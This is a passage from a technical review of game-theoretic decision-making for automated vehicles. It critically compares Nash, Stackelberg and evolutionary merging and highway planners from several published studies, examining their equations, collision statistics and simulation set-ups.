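These percentages are calculated from the published costs. For the normal overtaking car, Hang and colleagues give the comfort reduction as 34%, but their costs of 191 and 142 give 26%. In the merge, the Stackelberg car decided 0.2 to 0.5 seconds later. The aggressive Stackelberg car had a gap of 16.5 m by then instead of 13.8 m.

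A lower cost for the leader isn't surprising, because a leader can usually do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. The results don't include the other car's costs, so they can't show whether the leader gained at the follower's expense. The other car doesn't seem to have given way much, since it had sped up from 15 m/s to between 18.7 and 21.5 m/s by the time the automated car decided. The results also include only one value for each style and method, so they don't show how much the costs would vary between runs.

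It is also doubtful that the solution labelled Nash is a mutual best response. The published equations minimise each car's cost over its own action, but they don't set the other car's action to its equilibrium value. Hang and colleagues also describe each car as minimising its own cost without considering the other's decision.

The outcome then depends on what each car assumes about the other, and if those assumptions don't match, both could go or both could yield. The program may behave more sensibly than the equations imply, but the paper reports no test of whether either car could have gained by changing its action. The reduction of 20% or more is therefore not good evidence that Stackelberg works better than Nash.

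### A planner that prepares for both

The conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, the Delft group behind the branching merge planner, contains a cleaner comparison. Their planner treats the merge as a matrix game between the automated car and the group of nearby cars, which acts as a single player and can either Assert or Yield. Each of the automated car's actions is a five-second sequence of decisions. Every second, it picks a gap to aim for and decides whether to stay in its lane, change lanes or drive along a line between the two to see how the others respond. For every pair of actions, the planner simulates the traffic and adds up each side's penalties for collisions, lost speed, jerk and distance from the car's desired position.

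To simulate a driver who yields, the planner uses a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula. A driver on the highway treats the merging car as if it were already in the lane ahead, but farther away than it really is:

$$d = |\Delta x|\,\beta^{\,2|\Delta y|/w}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance between the cars along the road, $\Delta y$ the sideways distance and $w$ the lane width. A driver with $\beta = 1$ reacts to a merging car 10 m ahead as soon as it appears in the next lane. A driver with $\beta = 2$ reacts as though that car were 40 m ahead when it is a full lane away, and 20 m ahead when it is halfway across. Drivers with lower $\beta$ are therefore more accommodating.

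The planner has no access to the other drivers' actual costs, so it adjusts its estimates using their observed movements. It multiplies the cost of each group action by one minus that action's estimated probability. Suppose yielding would cost the group 6 and asserting would cost 4. If both are equally likely, the adjusted costs are 3 and 2, and the planner predicts that the group will assert. If the other cars' movements raise the probability of yielding to 70%, the adjusted costs are 1.8 and 2.8, and it predicts that the group will yield. This adjustment is a practical trick rather than standard game theory, and it makes the planner's "Nash equilibrium" partly a forecast of what the group will do.

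If there are several pure Nash equilibria, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined cost. If there are none, it uses the Stackelberg equilibrium with the automated car as follower. Zhang and colleagues tested 500 random starting positions for each of three initial beliefs and always found a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium the planner picked matched one of the two Stackelberg equilibria. As in the merging game, the concepts differed mainly in which car goes first.

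They then compared the Nash planner with one that always acted as Stackelberg leader and with EPSILON, an earlier planner that picks the trajectory that scores best under handcrafted rules. They ran each planner 200 times at each speed in the driving simulator CARLA, giving the car 100 m to merge.

| Planner | Collisions at about 5 m/s | Time to merge | Collisions at about 10 m/s | Time to merge |
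|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1% | 8.75 s | 5% | 6.92 s |
| Stackelberg leader | 6% | 8.17 s | 11% | 6.90 s |
| EPSILON | 2% | 8.28 s | 30% | 6.78 s |

Over both speeds, the Nash planner had 12 collisions in 400 runs and the Stackelberg leader had 34. If the two planners were equally safe, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The planners seem to differ only in the equilibrium they look for, so this is better evidence than most that the choice of equilibrium can affect safety.

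However, the traffic suited the Nash planner. Zhang and colleagues made the cars in the target lane selfish, so they responded only once the merging car was laterally close. A Stackelberg leader assumes that other cars will make room, and these often didn't. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* recommends Stackelberg models when drivers commit in a clear order and Nash models when they negotiate simultaneously. By that standard, the Stackelberg model was wrong for this traffic, and the leader might have done much better among drivers who treated its first move as a commitment.

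#### The branching plan

The journal version of the planner, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't commit to one equilibrium. The matrix game supplies several, including Nash and Stackelberg ones, each with predicted paths and a probability. The planner then looks for a tree of trajectories that minimises

$$J_{\text{shared}} + \sum_k b_k J_k$$

where $b_k$ is the probability of equilibrium $k$, $J_k$ is the cost of the branch planned for it, and $J_{\text{shared}}$ is the cost of the segment before the branches split. Since only the shared segment has to be safe under every equilibrium, a car that is unsure whether the mainline vehicle will yield can start drifting towards the lane marking, as long as it could still turn back safely.

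The tree relies on optimistic simplifications. After the split, the planner treats the other car's equilibrium as known and unchanging. It also treats that car's path along each branch as fixed. Replanning ten times a second limits the effect of errors in these assumptions. Collision avoidance is a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so the plan doesn't guarantee safety.

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in 100 on-ramp merges from INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic. They ran each merge once with the other cars replaying their recorded paths and once with those cars reacting according to the IDM.

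| Planner | How it predicts the others | Collisions, recorded traffic | Collisions, reactive traffic | Distance left to the lane centre, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-BMPC | Several equilibria, with branches | 0% | 0% | 1.21 m |
| NE-MPC | Nash | 0% | 0% | 1.20 m |
| SE-MPC | Stackelberg | 1% | 0% | 1.13 m |
| Y-MPC | Others always yield | 1% | 0% | 1.13 m |
| PGame | Nash, from sampled trajectories | 6% | 2% | 0.78 m |
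| iLQGame | Nash, from optimised trajectories | 5% | 1% | 0.92 m |

NE-MPC is the group's earlier planner. SE-MPC and Y-MPC scored almost the same on every measure, so in these scenes the Stackelberg forecast apparently amounted to assuming that everyone would yield.

The larger differences are between planners that use the same equilibrium concept. PGame and iLQGame both look for a Nash equilibrium, PGame by minimising a potential function, as the Nash controller of Kataria and colleagues does. Together they had 11 of the 13 collisions in recorded traffic, while NE-MPC had none. How a planner generates and evaluates trajectories evidently mattered more here than whether it used Nash or Stackelberg.

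The branching planner usually kept a larger margin than NE-MPC, but it didn't have fewer collisions. In one scene, where the car behind the gap slowed for a second and then sped up, the lowest time to collision (TTC) was 4.1 seconds with the branching planner and 2.5 seconds with NE-MPC, and Y-MPC crashed. The runs lasted only four seconds, and the leading planners were on average still more than a metre from the centre of the target lane at the end, so a crash late in the merge would not have counted.

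### An evolutionary merging planner

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, object that Nash and Stackelberg planners assume perfectly rational drivers, and that nobody on a real road has a clear role as leader. Their planner looks for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) instead. The automated car comes down the ramp and deals with the mainline cars one at a time, in the order in which they entered the merging area. With each, it plays this game:

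| | Mainline vehicle: Yield ($q$) | Mainline vehicle: Accelerate ($1-q$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated vehicle: Yield ($p$)** | $U_{11}, V_{11}$ | $U_{12}, V_{12}$ |
| **Automated vehicle: Merge ($1-p$)** | $U_{21}, V_{21}$ | $U_{22}, V_{22}$ |

Note that $p$ and $q$ are probabilities of yielding, whereas $x$ and $y$ in the merging game were shares of vehicles that go. Each payoff comes from the formula

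$$J_i = \omega\, t_i + (1-\omega)\, a_i^2 + \omega_s\, |a_i + a_j| \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_i = \frac{2(d_i - v_i t_i)}{t_i^2}$$

The first term measures efficiency using the time $t_i$ at which car $i$ reaches the merge point, which is $T$ seconds before the other car if car $i$ goes first and $T$ seconds after if it yields. The second measures comfort using the average acceleration $a_i$ needed to arrive at that time, starting from distance $d_i$ and speed $v_i$. The third is a safety penalty that applies only when both cars go or both yield ($\omega_s$ is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise). The driving style $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for aggressive drivers because they care more about time.

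Suppose both cars are 100 m from the merge point at 10 m/s, with $T = 2$ seconds. A car that goes first accelerates at 0.63 m/s² and arrives in 8 seconds, while a car that yields decelerates at 0.28 m/s² and arrives in 12 seconds. If $\omega$ is 0.5, $J$ is 4.2 for going first and 6.0 for yielding, before any penalty.

The quicker arrival has the lower number, so $J$ is a cost. Liu and colleagues call it a payoff, however, and don't mention a minus sign before it enters the replicator equation. Without one, the equation would reward harsh acceleration and conflict. The published formula for $t_i$ also swaps $+T$ and $-T$, which contradicts the explanation beside it and the formula the car later uses to merge. The simulated car drives sensibly, so the program presumably gets both right, but implementing the equations as printed would produce a different planner.

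Even with the signs corrected, the penalty for conflict can be too small. If both cars go in the example, the penalty adds 1.25 to each car's cost, for a total of about 5.4, which is still less than the 6.0 for yielding to a car that goes. Go is therefore the dominant action for both cars, and the only stable outcome is Conflict. The example has the structure of the merging game only if $\omega$ is below about 0.36 for both drivers. The planner has some protection, because it merges only when the stable outcome has $p$ lower than $q$. The car would then hold back, even though merging is the better action in its own table whatever the other car does.

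#### The stability test

To find the ESS, Liu and colleagues write a replicator equation for each role:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\big[q(U_{11}-U_{21}) + (1-q)(U_{12}-U_{22})\big]$$

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\big[p(V_{11}-V_{12}) + (1-p)(V_{21}-V_{22})\big]$$

They consider only the four outcomes in which each car takes one action for certain, and calculate the Jacobian at each. An outcome is stable if both eigenvalues are negative. For the outcome in which the automated car merges and the mainline car yields ($p = 0$, $q = 1$), the eigenvalues are

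$$\lambda_1 = U_{11} - U_{21} \qquad\qquad \lambda_2 = V_{22} - V_{21}$$

The first is negative if merging is better than yielding against a car that yields. The second is negative if yielding is better than accelerating against a car that merges. When both conditions hold, the outcome in which one car merges and the other yields is a strict pure Nash equilibrium. The same holds for the other three outcomes.

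A planner that looked for strict pure Nash equilibria in the same table would therefore accept the same outcomes, so evolutionary stability can't explain any advantage this planner has over a Nash planner. Bounded rationality also plays no part in the choice, because the planner checks only the signs of the eigenvalues and never tracks a population over time.

The paper gives no rule for choosing between two stable conventions, whereas NE-MPC selects the outcome with the lowest combined cost. Evolutionary dynamics could have helped with this choice, since a population's starting shares determine which convention it reaches, but the planner doesn't use them for that.

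#### Estimating driving style

The more original part of the planner estimates $\omega$ for each mainline driver from how that driver reacts. It starts with a range from 0 to 1 and uses the midpoint, 0.5. At each step, it predicts whether the driver will yield or accelerate and compares the prediction with the change in the car's speed.

If the planner predicted that the car would speed up but it didn't, the driver must care less about time than the planner estimated. The planner then lowers the top of the range to the lowest value of $\omega$ for which its prediction would have been right. If it predicted that the car would yield but the car sped up, it raises the bottom of the range in the same way. The midpoint of the range becomes the new estimate.

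In the example with both cars 100 m away, suppose the automated car presses ahead. The planner predicts that a mainline driver with an $\omega$ of 0.5 will accelerate, as would anyone above 0.36. If the driver slows down instead, the range for $\omega$ shrinks to between 0 and 0.36 and its estimate drops to 0.18. The planner now predicts that this driver will yield to a merging car.

Each update depends on a single comparison of speeds. A mainline driver who slows because of the car in front would look accommodating, and the automated car might merge in front of somebody who had no intention of letting it in. The method also assumes a driver's style never changes.

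The simulations had five mainline cars, all travelling at 10 m/s. In one run, the third car was aggressive. The automated car sped up after about 2 seconds, and the third car sped up half a second later. The automated car then revised its estimate and merged in front of a more conservative driver farther back. When the third car was conservative, the automated car merged ahead of it. When all five mainline cars were aggressive, the automated car kept slowing down before finally merging.

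### The 100-test comparison

Liu and colleagues compared their planner with NE-MPC, SE-MPC and PGame in 100 tests of the scenario with the aggressive third car. The jerk figures are for the mainline cars and measure how much the merge disturbed human drivers.

| | Evolutionary planner | NE-MPC | SE-MPC | PGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Mean jerk (m/s³) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
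| Maximum jerk (m/s³) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 4.77 |
| Terminal speed of a mainline car (m/s) | 9.12 | 8.75 | 8.41 | 7.88 |
| Mean TTC (s) | 6.22 | 4.51 | 5.85 | 5.45 |

The evolutionary planner was the best or joint best on every measure, but the collision counts are little evidence that it is safer. One collision against none is no evidence, because two equally safe planners with one collision between them would always split it that way. Six against none is weak evidence, because if PGame and the evolutionary planner were equally safe, one of them would still have all six collisions about 3% of the time.

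Even that calculation assumes 100 independent tests, but these all used the same starting positions and speeds, and only the third car's preferred time headway varied. Liu and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Unless they cut off the tail, about 2% of the draws would be below zero, which makes no sense for a headway.

The TTC row shows why average TTC is misleading. NE-MPC had the lowest average but no collisions, while PGame had a higher average and the most collisions.

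The terminal speeds are puzzling too. Liu and colleagues report them for the fifth mainline car to show how much the merge delays traffic. But by their list of starting positions, that car is the closest to the merge point, and the automated car merged well behind it in the run they describe. A car that follows the IDM shouldn't change speed because of a merge behind it. Perhaps the figures are for a different car, or some of the planners merged ahead of the fifth one.

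Liu and colleagues report collision rates of 0%, 1% and 6% for NE-MPC, SE-MPC and PGame, the same rates that Zhang and colleagues found earlier with recorded traffic that couldn't react. But Liu and colleagues say they used reactive traffic, for which the earlier rates were 0%, 0% and 2%. PGame's mean jerk of 0.42 also matches the earlier figure for recorded traffic, although that figure was the merging car's jerk. Small whole numbers can easily match by chance, and publishing the individual runs would show whether these did.

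#### What could explain the gain?

If the improvement in jerk is real, it probably comes from something other than the equilibrium concept. The planners also differ in their payoffs and in how they generate trajectories. PGame and NE-MPC both use Nash equilibrium, yet they differ as much as any two planners in the collision row.

Differences in how planners perform may come from their payoffs rather than their equilibrium concept. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* tests a Nash model in 93 close encounters, built from 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes. Replacing the elliptical collision penalty around each car with a heavier, rectangular one eliminated every collision and left no cars stuck, with the equilibrium concept unchanged.

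Style estimation could also help, since a planner that recognises an aggressive driver early can choose another gap without braking hard. But it isn't unique to the evolutionary planner. NE-MPC updates its estimates of whether others will yield, and the Stackelberg controller that Liu and colleagues cite for SE-MPC was designed to estimate aggressiveness. Timing may also contribute, since Liu and colleagues say that their planner starts interacting with the mainline cars earlier, which would give everyone longer to adjust.

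Separating these explanations would require running the evolutionary planner without its style estimation, and then with NE-MPC's payoffs, but the paper reports neither test. It also leaves out the branching planner, the strongest rival, although it cites the work that introduced that planner.

None of the mainline cars in these tests played a game. An "aggressive" driver in the IDM is one who follows closely, and the formula has no parameter like $\omega$ that weighs time against comfort. The planner was therefore estimating a number that the simulated drivers didn't have, so the accuracy of its estimates can't be measured. The drivers also didn't copy successful neighbours or change their habits, so the simulation had no evolving population in which a strategy could be stable.

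### Newer merging tests

Research since then has mostly compared Nash with Stackelberg or studied evolution separately. Chung and colleagues come closest to combining evolution with real traffic. They fitted a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which allows for imperfect choices, to 7,636 recorded lane changes, then used the resulting payoffs to simulate how behaviour evolves over repeated encounters. Cooperation increased whatever the share of automated vehicles. The payoffs formed a social dilemma, in which individual and joint interests conflict, in about 4% of lane changes for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver affected. The study describes how habits might develop but doesn't test a merging planner.

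In Kataria and colleagues' robot-car experiments at an intersection, the car's onboard computer took an average of about 0.04 milliseconds per decision with the Nash controller and 0.28 milliseconds with the Stackelberg one. Both times are so short that computing time is no reason to prefer either controller for two cars with a short list of accelerations.

Khan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations*, come nearer to a controlled comparison at a merge. Three vehicles drive in a convoy, and a fourth joins from a curved ramp. The researchers kept the costs the same and changed only who leads whom:

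| Structure | Who goes first |
|---|---|
| All four choose simultaneously (Nash) | Merging vehicle |
| Convoy leader leads the convoy, but not the merging vehicle | Merging vehicle |
| Convoy leader leads everyone, and the merging vehicle and the second convoy vehicle choose simultaneously | Convoy leader |
| Each vehicle leads the next in a chain, with the merging vehicle second | Convoy leader |

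The convoy leader's cost function favors staying a set distance ahead of the merging vehicle. When the convoy leader is the Stackelberg leader over that vehicle, it speeds up and stays in front. When the two choose simultaneously, it drives more cautiously and lets the merging vehicle in ahead. The relationship between these two vehicles determined who went first, as it does in the merging game, and the rest of the hierarchy had no effect.

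All four outcomes were safe, but the set-up made that likely. One solver planned for all the vehicles, so they couldn't act on different assumptions about which one was leading. Each vehicle's cost function also included near-collisions between any two vehicles, even those it wasn't involved in. Khan and colleagues didn't include an evolutionary planner or test what happens when the merging vehicle also plans as the leader.

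## The four-vehicle highway comparison

*Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Tian and Lin, 2025) has the most direct comparison of the three approaches so far. It simulates four automated cars on a highway under evolutionary, Nash and Stackelberg controllers. The evolutionary controller had the fewest collisions and, for most of the cars, the highest speeds. Tian and Lin also counted collisions for the evolutionary part alone, without the controller's "causal" module, which adjusts each car's behaviour according to its history.

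The reasons given for trying an evolutionary controller are sensible. No central computer coordinates the cars on a highway, so each makes its own decisions. Fixed rules adapt poorly to complicated traffic, and optimisation can take a lot of computing. A Stackelberg controller needs a leader, which is awkward in a group of four. In the evolutionary controller, each car evaluates at most 41 speeds independently, so four cars need at most 164 evaluations per time step. A table of every combination of those speeds would have about 2.8 million cells.

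### How each car picks its speed

At every time step, each car works out a reward with four parts:

$$R = \frac{S}{\max(d, 1)} + E\,\frac{v}{\bar v} + R_{\text{coop}} + A$$

The first part is for safety. In it, $d$ is the distance in metres to the next car in line and $S$ is a constant. The second part is for efficiency, and uses the car's speed $v$, the average speed of all four cars $\bar v$ and another constant $E$. The third, which Tian and Lin call cooperation, is a penalty for past collisions. It is a random number between the lowest and highest collision counts at any earlier time step, multiplied by a negative constant. The last part, $A$, is the causal adjustment. It is the average of the car's past "causal influence", a measure of how its positions have been related to its rewards, plus random noise.

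The car then either copies another car (imitation) or searches for a better speed of its own (mutation). It imitates with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A-\alpha)}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the midpoint of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. With $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.22$, for example, a car whose adjustment is zero imitates 25% of the time, which is the share in the paper's diagram of the method. In one of the paper's examples, the causal influence moves between −0.1 and 0.1. With the noise left out, that would shift the probability of imitation between 17% and 35%.

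A car that imitates finds the nearby car with the highest reward and takes that car's speed, plus a small random amount, as its trial speed. A car that mutates tries speeds within 2 m/s of its current speed, in steps of 0.1 m/s, leaving out any beyond the speed limits. For each speed, it predicts its next position and the reward there. It then adopts the speed with the highest reward.

Lane changes are separate from this choice. At each step, a car has a 10% chance of considering one, and it moves over if the next lane has enough room. Its sideways path follows a fifth-degree polynomial, so the car starts and finishes the move with no sideways speed or acceleration. If two cars come closer than a minimum distance, the program penalises them and adjusts their speeds to reduce the danger.

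### The results

In the first test, all four cars drive in a single lane. In the second, the highway has two lanes and one car wants to change lanes. The cars start at random speeds of 10 to 20 m/s and random distances of 10 to 20 m from each other, and the published curves cover 10 seconds. Tian and Lin averaged collisions over 100 runs, and time to collision (TTC), speed and reward over 10 runs.

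| Controller | Collisions per run, one lane | Collisions per run, with a lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary with causal module | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Plain evolutionary | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Stackelberg | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Nash | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The causal version did best in both tests. The plain evolutionary version beat Nash and Stackelberg in the single-lane test, but in the lane-change test it had more than three times as many collisions as Stackelberg. The evolutionary part alone therefore can't explain why the causal version did best.

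The causal controller's lead over Stackelberg in the second test is also fragile. It averaged 0.4 collisions per run against Stackelberg's 0.7, or 40 collisions against 70 over 100 runs. Some of the Nash and Stackelberg runs had between 5 and 10 collisions, so three Stackelberg runs with 10 collisions each could account for the whole difference.

The speed results look more decisive. In one lane, the second, third and fourth cars averaged about 10 to 15 m/s with the causal controller. They often drove at 5 to 10 m/s with the Stackelberg controller, and they stayed below 5 m/s with the Nash controller.

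Tian and Lin then repeated the lane-change test with three different penalties for a collision. The speeds below are for the same three cars.

| Collision penalty | Causal evolutionary | Stackelberg | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 10–15 m/s | Below 10 m/s | Often below 5 m/s |
| −200 | 10–15 m/s | Below 10 m/s | Often below 5 m/s |
| −300 | 10–15 m/s | In between, with wide variation | Near zero |

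The first car, however, was usually slower under the causal controller than under the other two when the penalty was −100 or −200. Tian and Lin interpret this as a sacrifice that lets the other cars go faster. But this car seems to start in front, judging by their numbering, and a slower car there doesn't normally help those behind it unless they overtake.

The paper presents the penalty tests as evidence that the controller works under different settings. But in the published algorithm, the program applies the penalty after a car has chosen its speed, and doesn't include the penalty in the reward for a trial speed. The penalty can influence later choices only indirectly, by changing which car the others copy or how often they copy, so it is unsurprising that the causal controller's speeds stayed the same. The paper reports speeds but no collision counts for these tests, so they don't show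 whether a larger penalty made any of the controllers safer.

### What counted as a collision

In this study, a "collision" means that two cars are less than a safe distance apart along the road and less than a lane width apart sideways, whether or not they touch.

It also checks for collisions at every time step, so a long period of close following could be counted as many collisions. That would explain the high counts in the worst one-lane runs, 16 with Nash and 18 with Stackelberg. Four cars in a single lane form only three neighbouring pairs, so 18 separate crashes in ten seconds are very unlikely.

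If these were real crashes, even the best controller would be unusable. Four cars travelling at 12.5 m/s cover a combined 500 m in ten seconds, so 1.5 collisions per run would be 3 per kilometre driven.

Counting close approaches is still useful, but here the counts may mostly reflect how hard each controller can brake at the start. If the starting speeds and gaps are evenly distributed over their ranges, about one neighbouring pair in five starts with a TTC below 4 seconds, the paper's safety threshold. In the worst case, a car at 20 m/s starts 10 m behind one at 10 m/s and will hit it in one second unless one of the cars reacts.

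The causal controller may be able to brake unrealistically hard. It can change a car's speed by 2 m/s in one time step, and the step seems to be short, because the plotted causal influence rises and falls within half a second. If the step is 0.1 seconds, the car can brake at 20 m/s², about twice what good brakes can do on a dry road. A Nash or Stackelberg controller limited to realistic braking would be at a serious disadvantage, regardless of which equilibrium it used.

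#### Negative times to collision

The TTC results don't help determine which controller is safer. The paper defines TTC as infinite when the rear car is not catching up, so it could be negative only if the two cars overlapped. But the plotted averages for Nash and Stackelberg drop as low as −300 seconds, so the program must have used a different formula.

Tian and Lin explain that TTC is negative when the rear car is slower than the one ahead, which they consider inefficient. But they also interpret the drop to −300 seconds as a sign of high collision risk. Under their explanation, a single harmless run could cause this drop. Suppose that in one of ten runs the two cars drive at almost exactly the same speed, with a 15 m gap opening at 5 mm per second. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives a TTC of −3,000 seconds. If TTC is 10 seconds in each of the other nine runs, the average is −291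 seconds.

The paper's other TTC evidence is an example run for each test, in which every car controlled by the causal version keeps its TTC above 8 seconds. These runs show that the controller can drive safely from those starting positions, but not how often it does so from other positions.

### An evolutionary controller without evolution

Liu and colleagues' planner includes replicator equations and tests which outcomes are stable, but the four-car controller doesn't calculate how the share of any strategy changes or test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

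Imitation can produce the replicator equation, as in Schlag's result, if drivers are more likely to copy another driver who is doing much better than they are. Here, a car's probability of imitating depends on random noise and the car's own history. The other cars' rewards determine only which car it copies.

As printed, the algorithm doesn't complete the copying. It stores the neighbour's speed as a trial speed, but sets the car's new speed from a different variable, the best speed found so far. In the imitation branch, that variable still holds the car's current speed, so a car that imitates doesn't change speed. The actual program may well differ from the printed version. If cars did copy each other's speeds, the speeds would tend to even out and gaps would stop closing, which could be a good way to prevent collisions in a single lane.

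A car on a real road would also need to know its neighbours' rewards, which it can't see. Tian and Lin assume connected cars, which could send each other this information. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to assume perfect communication between vehicles.

#### A short-sighted best response

The mutation step in this controller systematically searches for the best available speed, given what the other cars are doing. This is a best response, limited to nearby speeds and one time step ahead. In evolutionary theory, by contrast, mutation is random variation, and selection then favours the variants that do better.

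The cars also choose their speeds in turn. If the random terms were left out and the cars reached speeds that none of them would change, they would be at a local Nash equilibrium of the one-step game. The comparison between "evolutionary" and "Nash" may therefore be largely between two ways of looking for a Nash equilibrium.

Looking only one step ahead makes the controller slow to notice danger. Suppose that $S = -100$, $E = 10$ and the time step is 0.1 seconds. All four cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and one of them is 20 m behind the next. Its options include these:

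| Trial speed | Safety | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | −4.95 | 8.97 | 4.02 |
| 15 m/s | −5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 17 m/s | −5.05 | 10.97 | 5.92 |

The car speeds up because a tenth of a second at the higher speed hardly changes the gap. If the others keep to 15 m/s, it prefers higher speeds until the gap shrinks to about 5 m. It then has to brake very hard, which the simulator may allow with a limit of 2 m/s per step. These constants are invented, and different ones would make the car react earlier or later.

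The sign of $S$ in the example is also a guess. The program presumably uses a negative number, because with a positive $S$ the safety reward would double when the distance fell from 20 m to 10 m, and both main terms would reward the car for closing the gap. However, Tian and Lin call $S$ a baseline reward, which suggests a positive number.

#### Which rewards affect the choice?

Only the safety and efficiency terms can systematically favour one trial speed over another. The causal adjustment adds the same amount to the reward for every speed, so it can't change which speed is best. The cooperation term doesn't depend on the trial speed either. If the program draws a new random number for each speed it tries, the term makes the choice partly random once collision counts have varied between time steps. If the program draws one number for all speeds, the term has no effect on the choice. The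 term doesn't reward a car for making room in either case.

The efficiency term is also odd for a controller meant to make cars cooperate. Each car gets $E$ times its speed divided by the average speed, so the four cars' efficiency rewards always add up to $4E$, however fast they drive. A car can raise its reward only by driving faster relative to the others, which lowers theirs.

### What does the causal module do?

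The comparison between the causal and plain versions may be the most informative one in the study. The causal version had 46% fewer collisions in one lane and 84% fewer with a lane change. The two versions appear to share the same rewards and speed search, and if they do, the causal module must be responsible for the difference.

It is much less clear how it did this. The module measures causal influence by correlating a car's past positions with its rewards. But as printed, it repeats a single reward to fill a list as long as the list of positions. A correlation is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both are zero when every number in one list is the same, so the correlation is undefined. The published plots show ordinary, changing values, so the program must calculate something else.

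Using the full history of rewards would fix the arithmetic, but it wouldn't make the measure causal. A car's position along the road increases as long as the car moves forward, so any reward that also rises steadily will be strongly correlated with position, whatever caused the rise.

Since the adjustment can't affect the search, the module can influence a car's speed only by changing how often the car imitates. Tian and Lin report that every car's causal influence was positive by the end of both example runs, and a positive influence makes imitation more frequent. If the program follows the printed algorithm, where imitation means keeping the same speed, the module makes cars change speed less often. That might reduce close approaches by restraining the tendency to speed up.

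An easy way to test this would be to replace the measured influence with random numbers of about the same size, or to fix the probability of imitation at several values. If collisions fell just as much, learning from history would not be the reason.

The reward totals don't clear this up. For the one-lane test, Tian and Lin give cumulative rewards of 93,359 for the causal controller and 57,848 for the plain one. But the label on their graph gives −57,848 for the plain controller, which would increase the difference from about 35,500 to 151,200. Another figure gives different rewards for the same test. Whichever numbers are right, a higher total can't come from higher average speeds, because the four cars' efficiency rewards always add up to the same amount.

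### The missing Nash and Stackelberg controllers

The paper's largest gap is its lack of an algorithm for either the Nash or the Stackelberg controller. Readers therefore can't tell what payoffs, time horizons and braking limits these controllers used, or which car was the Stackelberg leader. They also can't tell whether the program adjusted the speeds of cars that came too close under every controller or only under the evolutionary ones.

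The results suggest that something was wrong with the Nash controller. With a penalty of −300, its first car slowed to 2 or 3 m/s and the others almost stopped. A car with an open road ahead would gain by speeding up under almost any payoff that rewards progress, so this behavior is unlikely to be an equilibrium. Perhaps the controller put an extreme weight on safety, or its solver failed and fell back on braking. Either would make it a poor representative of Nash planners such as ALGAMES, which could merge into dense traffic.

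Neither test involves much strategic interaction. In the single-lane test, cars don't compete for gaps, and each only has to keep its distance from the one ahead. The study doesn't include the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which was designed for this task. In the second test, the evolutionary controller changes lanes only when it finds enough room, so no other car has to decide whether to yield. The paper's example lane change takes 8.14 seconds, so a change that long would have to start within about the first two seconds of a ten-second run to finish.

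The Stackelberg controller had 81% fewer collisions in the lane-change scenario than in the single-lane one, while the Nash controller had 33% fewer and the plain evolutionary controller 11% fewer. The extra room could have helped all three, but it doesn't explain why the Stackelberg controller improved so much more. That may be because a lane change gives the cars a natural order, since one car moves over and the others respond. Checking this would require knowing how the controller assigned its leaders.

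#### Repeating the test

The preprint's September 2025 listing links to no code and gives no journal version, so repeating the study would mean reconstructing much of it. Kataria and colleagues describe their tests briefly but give the main details, stating which controller each car runs, which role it has and how fast it starts. In one pair of runs, for example, the tested car uses the Nash controller first and then the Stackelberg one. Both times it starts from rest and faces an obstacle that keeps moving at 0.4 m/s whatever the car does. The researchers also simulate a Stackelberg leader against a car running the Nash controller, a pairing that the four-car study doesn't report.

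A replication would need the same details for the highway test, as well as the reward constants, the length of the time step, the safe distance and the braking limit. All the controllers could then use the same rewards and the same 41 speeds. In the Nash version, the cars could revise their speeds in turn until none could raise its reward by changing only its own speed, with a limit on the number of rounds in case they never settled. In the Stackelberg version, the front car of each pair could try every speed against the best reply of the car behind, which means checking only 1,681 combinations of speeds.

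Every controller should start from the same 100 sets of positions and speeds, and the program should count physical contact separately from close approaches. Adding the IDM would show whether any of the game-based controllers does better than a car that only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

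## Efficiency when many vehicles choose lanes

A planner can handle every merge well and still add to congestion, because each lane choice also slows vehicles outside the merge. Traffic engineers study this with Wardrop equilibrium, which Wardrop described in 1952. It is a division of traffic among lanes or routes in which no driver can shorten their own travel time by switching. All the lanes in use then have the same travel time, and any empty lane would take at least as long. *An Extended Game-Theoretic Model for Aggregate Lane Choice Behavior of Vehicles* (Li, Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) calls it an aggregate type of Nash equilibrium, since each driver plays a best response to the whole flow of traffic instead of to one opponent.

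A Wardrop equilibrium can waste a lot of time. Suppose 60 cars reach a bottleneck with two lanes. The slow lane always takes 60 seconds, and the fast lane takes one second for every car that uses it. All 60 cars choose the fast lane and spend 60 seconds there, because nobody would gain by leaving it. If 30 cars used the slow lane instead, they would still take 60 seconds, but the other 30 cars would take only 30 seconds. If drivers took turns using the slow lane, each would save 15 seconds on average. Selfish drivers would not keep to this arrangement, because anyone in the slow lane could switch and get through in 31 seconds. A driver who switches counts their own saving but ignores the extra second they add for each of the 30 cars already in the fast lane.

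### Stay or bypass at a weaving ramp

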